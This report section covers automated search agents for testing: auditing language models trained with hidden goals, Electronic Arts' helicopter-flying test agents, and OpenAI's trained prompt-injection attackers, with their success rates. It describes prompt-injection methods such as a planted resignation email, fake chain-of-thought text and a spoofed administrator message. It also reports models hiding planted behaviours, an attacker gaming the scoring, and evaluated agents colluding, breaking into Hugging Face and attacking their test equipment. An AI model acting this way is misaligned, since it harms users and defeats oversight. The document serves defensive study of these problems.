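Repeating a measurement helps less with a judge's verdicts than with frame times, because a judge that misunderstands a policy may make the same mistake every time. A tester needs a different judge or a person to catch that mistake.

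### Failures that the search misses

Testers can spot repeated and false findings by examining an agent's output, but they can't spot missed failures that way. A second search may reveal a few of them, as the play-only kart driver did for RELINE. To measure what share of failures a search misses, the tester has to know which failures exist, which usually means planting faults.

In 2025, Anthropic tested an investigating agent on language models that it had deliberately trained to misbehave. One model had a hidden goal that it had learned to keep secret. The agent could talk to the model, search its training data and inspect its internal activity. It identified the goal in 13% of single attempts. It often failed because it settled on an early theory and stopped considering others. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

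If attempts were independent, four of them would include at least one success 43% of the time, since 1 − 0.87⁴ ≈ 0.43. But pooling attempts is useful only if the method can also recognise the right answer among four different theories. Anthropic had used the same hidden-goal model while developing the agent, so the agent may do worse on an unfamiliar model.

A second agent held hundreds of conversations looking for any worrying behaviour, and found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. With only ten to find, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate runs from about 35% to 93%. People also had to read many suspicious transcripts to pick out the real findings.

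Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a much larger test, *AuditBench*. They planted 14 behaviours in versions of Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, invented citations and a subtle preference for Russia's interests. They used two ways of planting each behaviour and two ways of training the model not to admit to it, which gave 56 models. An investigating agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 examined each model and then made ten guesses. It succeeded if any guess matched the planted behaviour.

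The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation alone. The most useful extra tool, which used another model to write varied openings for the target to continue, raised the rate to 58.0%. Other tools sometimes made the agent worse by producing false leads. One altered the target's internal activity to make it more honest, but the target then often confessed to faults it didn't have, and the success rate fell to 22.3%.

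The result also depended on how Sheshadri and colleagues had planted the behaviour. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest kind of model, which had learned its behaviour from documents describing it. It succeeded in 22.2% of runs on the hardest kind, which had learned from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing. A tester who used only the easiest kind would overestimate how much the search finds. Real faults may be even harder to find, or different, because nobody planted them through a short period of training.

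The agents in both studies followed prompts and were not trained by reinforcement learning to search. *AuditBench* mentions Transluce's reward-trained investigators as related work but does not test them. No published study appears to have measured how many planted behaviours a reward-trained search finds in a language model. RELINE was tested on planted faults, but it was rewarded for finding those same faults throughout training. A comparable test of what a language-model search misses would need a reward based on a general description of bad behaviour, written by someone who didn't know which behaviours had been planted.

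## Reports from production systems

The games company Electronic Arts and OpenAI have both described using trained agents to test their own products. Electronic Arts rewarded its agents for moving around, while OpenAI rewards its agents for making another model misbehave.

### Flying helicopters at Electronic Arts

Electronic Arts already tested its games with scripted bots. Testing Battlefield V's 601 features by hand would have taken about half a million hours, according to Gillberg, Bergdahl and colleagues (2023) in *Technical Challenges of Deploying Reinforcement Learning Agents for Game Testing*. They added learned agents to the tests of Battlefield 2042 and the 2023 version of Dead Space, for movements that were hard to script. In Battlefield 2042, the agents flew helicopters. Before release, even expert players struggled to steer the helicopters, and their flight settings kept changing.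 In Dead Space, the agents steered a character through zero gravity. Scripts still chose the destinations and controlled the rest of the bots' behaviour.

The project built on Bergdahl, Gordillo and colleagues (2020), in *Augmenting Automated Game Testing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, who had used agents to visit more of a game, find exploits and judge how difficult a map was. The helicopter test had a narrower purpose, which was to check that a helicopter could reach every intended place without getting stuck. At each step, the agent's reward was

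r = α/d + βh + γc + ψa,

where d is the distance from the straight line between two waypoints, h measures how directly the agent faces the next waypoint, c is how much closer it has come since the last step, and a is 1 on arrival and 0 otherwise. The other letters are weights. Helicopters also lost points for flying on their side or upside down.

RELINE rewarded its agents both for playing well and for slow frames. Electronic Arts rewarded its agents only for playing well, so they reveal a fault when they fail to get somewhere they should be able to reach. Somebody then has to work out whether the game or the agent caused the failure, which Gillberg and colleagues say is hard because the agent can't explain its behaviour.

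Adding frame rate to the reward would have been difficult. To speed up training, the team used a flat test level without textures and ran 250 helicopters at once on five servers. Rendering times from such a level would be of little use for predicting those in the real game. Tufano and colleagues also needed a server with nothing else running to get reliable timings. Dead Space is a single-player game, so the team could run only seven agents at a time.

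Much of the effort went into fitting the agents into a game that was still changing. The team first built a simplified prototype in a different game engine to try out rewards and networks quickly. The agents also had to be small, because the existing automated tests allowed less than 100 microseconds per decision. The agents received positions and speeds as numbers instead of images, partly because new textures could have made an agent trained on images perform worse.

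Several shortcuts failed. When the team ran the game faster than normal, parked helicopters fell through the ground. They tried an algorithm that learns from less play, but its results were less stable. Learning from recordings of human pilots worked poorly because people couldn't yet fly the helicopters well. Any change to the game would also have made the recordings obsolete. Gillberg and colleagues advise other studios to train on a stable copy of the game, expect to retrain as it changes, and use reinforcement learning only where scripts don't work well enough.

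They conclude that adding such agents to a real production is possible but difficult. They don't report how many bugs the agents found or compare them with scripted pilots on the same routes, so we can't tell whether the agents were worth the effort.

### Attacking a browser agent

OpenAI's attacker for the ChatGPT Atlas browser agent searches for prompt injections. A prompt injection is a malicious instruction hidden in something an AI agent reads, such as an email or a web page, to make the agent obey the attacker instead of the user. George Chalhoub, a researcher at University College London, told Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, that the attack is difficult to deal with because it "collapses the boundary between the data and the instructions".

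In OpenAI's demonstration, the attacker puts an email in a user's inbox with instructions to send a resignation letter. When the user later asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent reads the email in the course of the task and resigns on the user's behalf.

The attacker tests its drafts in a simulator that shows it the browser agent's reasoning, which OpenAI hides from outsiders. The attacker can therefore learn why a draft failed, while an outsider would see only that it did. This improves OpenAI's chances of finding an attack first, but it also means that the effort its attacker needs is a poor estimate of what an outsider would need.

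Besides the delayed rewards, OpenAI gives two reasons for using reinforcement learning. It could train its most capable models directly as attackers, so the attacker should improve with each new generation of models. It could also keep adding computing power to the search, which resembles how human attackers try a strategy, learn from the result and try again.

Most earlier automated attacks made a model produce a particular piece of text or take a single unwanted action. The Atlas attacker could lead the agent through harmful tasks that took tens or hundreds of steps, and it used some strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human red teaming or in outside reports.

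When the attacker finds a new kind of attack, OpenAI trains an updated browser agent against it, focusing on the attacks that still work. The company also uses records of the attacks to improve its monitoring and the safety instructions it gives the agent. In December 2025, it sent a retrained agent to all Atlas users because of one such discovery. OpenAI can also imitate attacks it sees outsiders using and put them through the same process.

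The announcement included no success rates from before or after the update, so it doesn't show how much the retraining helped. Charlie Eriksen, a security researcher at Aikido Security, told Nolan that this kind of testing can catch obvious failures but doesn't settle whose instructions an agent should follow.

### Training attackers and defenders together

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) gives OpenAI's figures for a more general attacker, also called GPT-Red. OpenAI trained it from GPT-5.5, using about as much computing power as the company uses for reinforcement learning on a main GPT model.

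In each round of training, GPT-Red gets a goal, such as stealing private data, and one place where it can insert text, such as a search result or the body of an email. It can try drafts on the target. Sometimes it then sees everything the target did, and often the probabilities of the words the target wrote. It then submits a final attack. Programs and language models reject attacks that break the rules, for instance by changing something a real attacker couldn't reach. GPT-Red earns a reward only if its attack is valid and achieves the goal.

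The targets learn at the same time. They earn rewards for resisting the attack and for finishing the user's original task, so they can't do well just by ignoring everything they read. Wallace and colleagues used many different targets because an attacker trained against only one often settled on a narrow class of strategies.

Some of the attackers also learned to exploit the scoring. In one test, the target had instructions never to output emojis, symbols or pictograms. The attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, and the checking program counted the Chinese characters as a violation. Wallace and colleagues say their attackers commonly use ambiguous cases like this. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says the company later improved the grading to remove ambiguity and make it harder to exploit.

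### How much the training added

OpenAI's announcement *GPT-Red* (2026) compares its attacker, GPT-Red, with human red teamers on scenarios from a public competition. GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, and the human red teamers succeeded in 13%.

Reinforcement learning accounts for only part of this difference. GPT-5.5, the model GPT-Red started from, did about as well as the humans when it had to submit a single attack without testing it, and significantly better when it could try drafts on the target. Wallace and colleagues add that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not.

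Another experiment isolates the effect of training more clearly, because both attackers had the same tools. GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 each tried to steal data from a coding agent in ten scenarios that were not part of GPT-Red's training, with three runs per attacker. They made similar progress on the easier scenarios, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept finding attacks that worked.

### How well the retrained models resist

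OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, whose largest version is called Sol. Attacks on the retrained model succeed much more often in some tests than in others.

| Attacks on GPT-5.6 | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Human attacks from the public competition, run again | 0% |
| GPT-Red, writing as the user (direct) | 0.05% |
| GPT-Red, hiding text in material the model reads (indirect) | 3.77% |
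| "Fake chain-of-thought" attacks | Under 10% |
| Difficult attacks and types of task kept out of training | 11% to almost 50% |
| Attacks selected by the security company Gray Swan, 15 attempts per scenario | 27.0% |

The 3.77% rate is for Sol and comes from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), which also reports 3.32% and 2.94% for the two smaller versions. TechRepublic notes that these rates are not the probability of a breach in real use. OpenAI ran its indirect test without the other safeguards its products have, which makes attacks more likely to succeed. But a real attacker can try many times. If each attempt had an independent 3.77% chance of success, an attacker would have a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred attempts. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* makes the same point about repeated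 attempts.

The 0% success rate for human attacks is limited evidence of robustness, because nobody adapted those attacks to the new model. In a fake chain-of-thought attack, the inserted text imitates the target's reasoning, and the target may continue from it as if it were its own. An early version of GPT-Red discovered this method. Its success rate fell from more than 95% on GPT-5.1 to under 10% on the new model, a large improvement against a known type of attack.

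OpenAI continued this training for its next main model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that resistance to GPT-Red's indirect attacks rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so the attacks' success rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%. For Gray Swan's attacks, the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts fell from 27.0% to 8.5%.

The two tests use different measures, so they can be compared only roughly. If GPT-Red's attempts were independent, at least one in 15 would succeed 44% of the time against Sol and 3% of the time against Astra. That is a 14-fold improvement, compared with a threefold improvement on Gray Swan's attacks. Astra may therefore have become especially good at resisting the kind of attacker OpenAI trains against. The gain on Gray Swan's attacks is still substantial, and it is better evidence that the model would resist other attackers.

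### Whether a fix moves the weakness

Both companies gave their agents information that an outsider wouldn't have, but they fix the problems their agents find in different ways. If a helicopter gets stuck on a building, a developer can change the building or the flight controls, then repeat the flight to check whether the change worked. When GPT-Red finds an attack, OpenAI retrains the model, which may change its behaviour on any input. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6's ordinary abilities did not decline, whereas those of some of the retrained network controllers did.

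Electronic Arts' account gives no evidence on whether fixing one place in the game caused problems in another. The company's main difficulty was that changes to the game could stop the testing agent from working. OpenAI's attacker, by contrast, learns partly from changes to its target.

Wallace and colleagues saw new weaknesses replace old ones in controlled experiments that used the same kind of training, but with a different attacker and a smaller GPT-5 model as the target. The attacker's success rate dipped whenever the target learned to resist a strategy, then recovered as the attacker found another. Simple attacks, such as telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions, appeared early in training, while fake chain-of-thought attacks came later. The target's resistance to separate test attacks rose fairly steadily during training, so the fixes seem to have made it more resistant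 overall, even though the attacker kept finding new strategies that worked.

Resistance to one kind of attack may not carry over to another. GPT-Red had less training on jailbreaks than on prompt injections, and OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol resisted jailbreaks about as well as GPT-5.5 did. Astra improved on both after further training.

Google also continuously tests past, current and future versions of its Gemini models with attacks that adapt to their defences, as Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*. According to SecurityWeek, adapting the attack raised its success rate against Gemini 2.0's defences in 16 of 24 cases. This result supports repeated testing but not reinforcement learning in particular, because an attacker can adapt by revising its prompts without any training. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s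 continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, also says that a company cannot solve indirect prompt injection once and move on.

### Search agents near live systems

OpenAI has tried GPT-Red on one live system, a vending machine in its office run by an AI agent called Vendy. Vendy talks to customers, sets prices and orders stock. GPT-Red first practised on a simulation, then attacked the real agent with a message with false details that made it seem to come from a trusted administrator. It achieved all three of its goals, getting Vendy to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order an item worth more than $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order.

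The test shows that attacks found in a simulation can work on the real system. A successful attack on a live service also has real effects, which the tester has to limit or reverse. OpenAI reported the weaknesses and said that new safeguards were being tested. The company uses GPT-Red only internally so that outsiders don't gain its capabilities.

A capable agent can also cause harm that nobody asked for. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August that many supposedly isolated agents had communicated and joined the attack. In October, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. None of these agents had been assigned to test the systems they affected.

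The incidents are still relevant to search agents, because attacking the test equipment may be an easier way for an agent to get a high score than completing the task. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of this behaviour. It gave models very hard hacking problems that required them to retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag, and put a second, easier flag in the surrounding test equipment. GPT-5.6 Sol, running at its highest reasoning effort and without production safeguards, made a substantial attack on the equipment in 55.4% of runs. Astra never did, although OpenAI cautions that the test covers only two planted services and can't show that Astra would stay within every boundary.

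OpenAI also tightened its controls on training and evaluation. For Astra and similar models, it now isolates this work more strictly and monitors the agents' reasoning and everything they do with tools. The monitoring alerts people who can stop the work. OpenAI paused any work that did not meet the new requirements.
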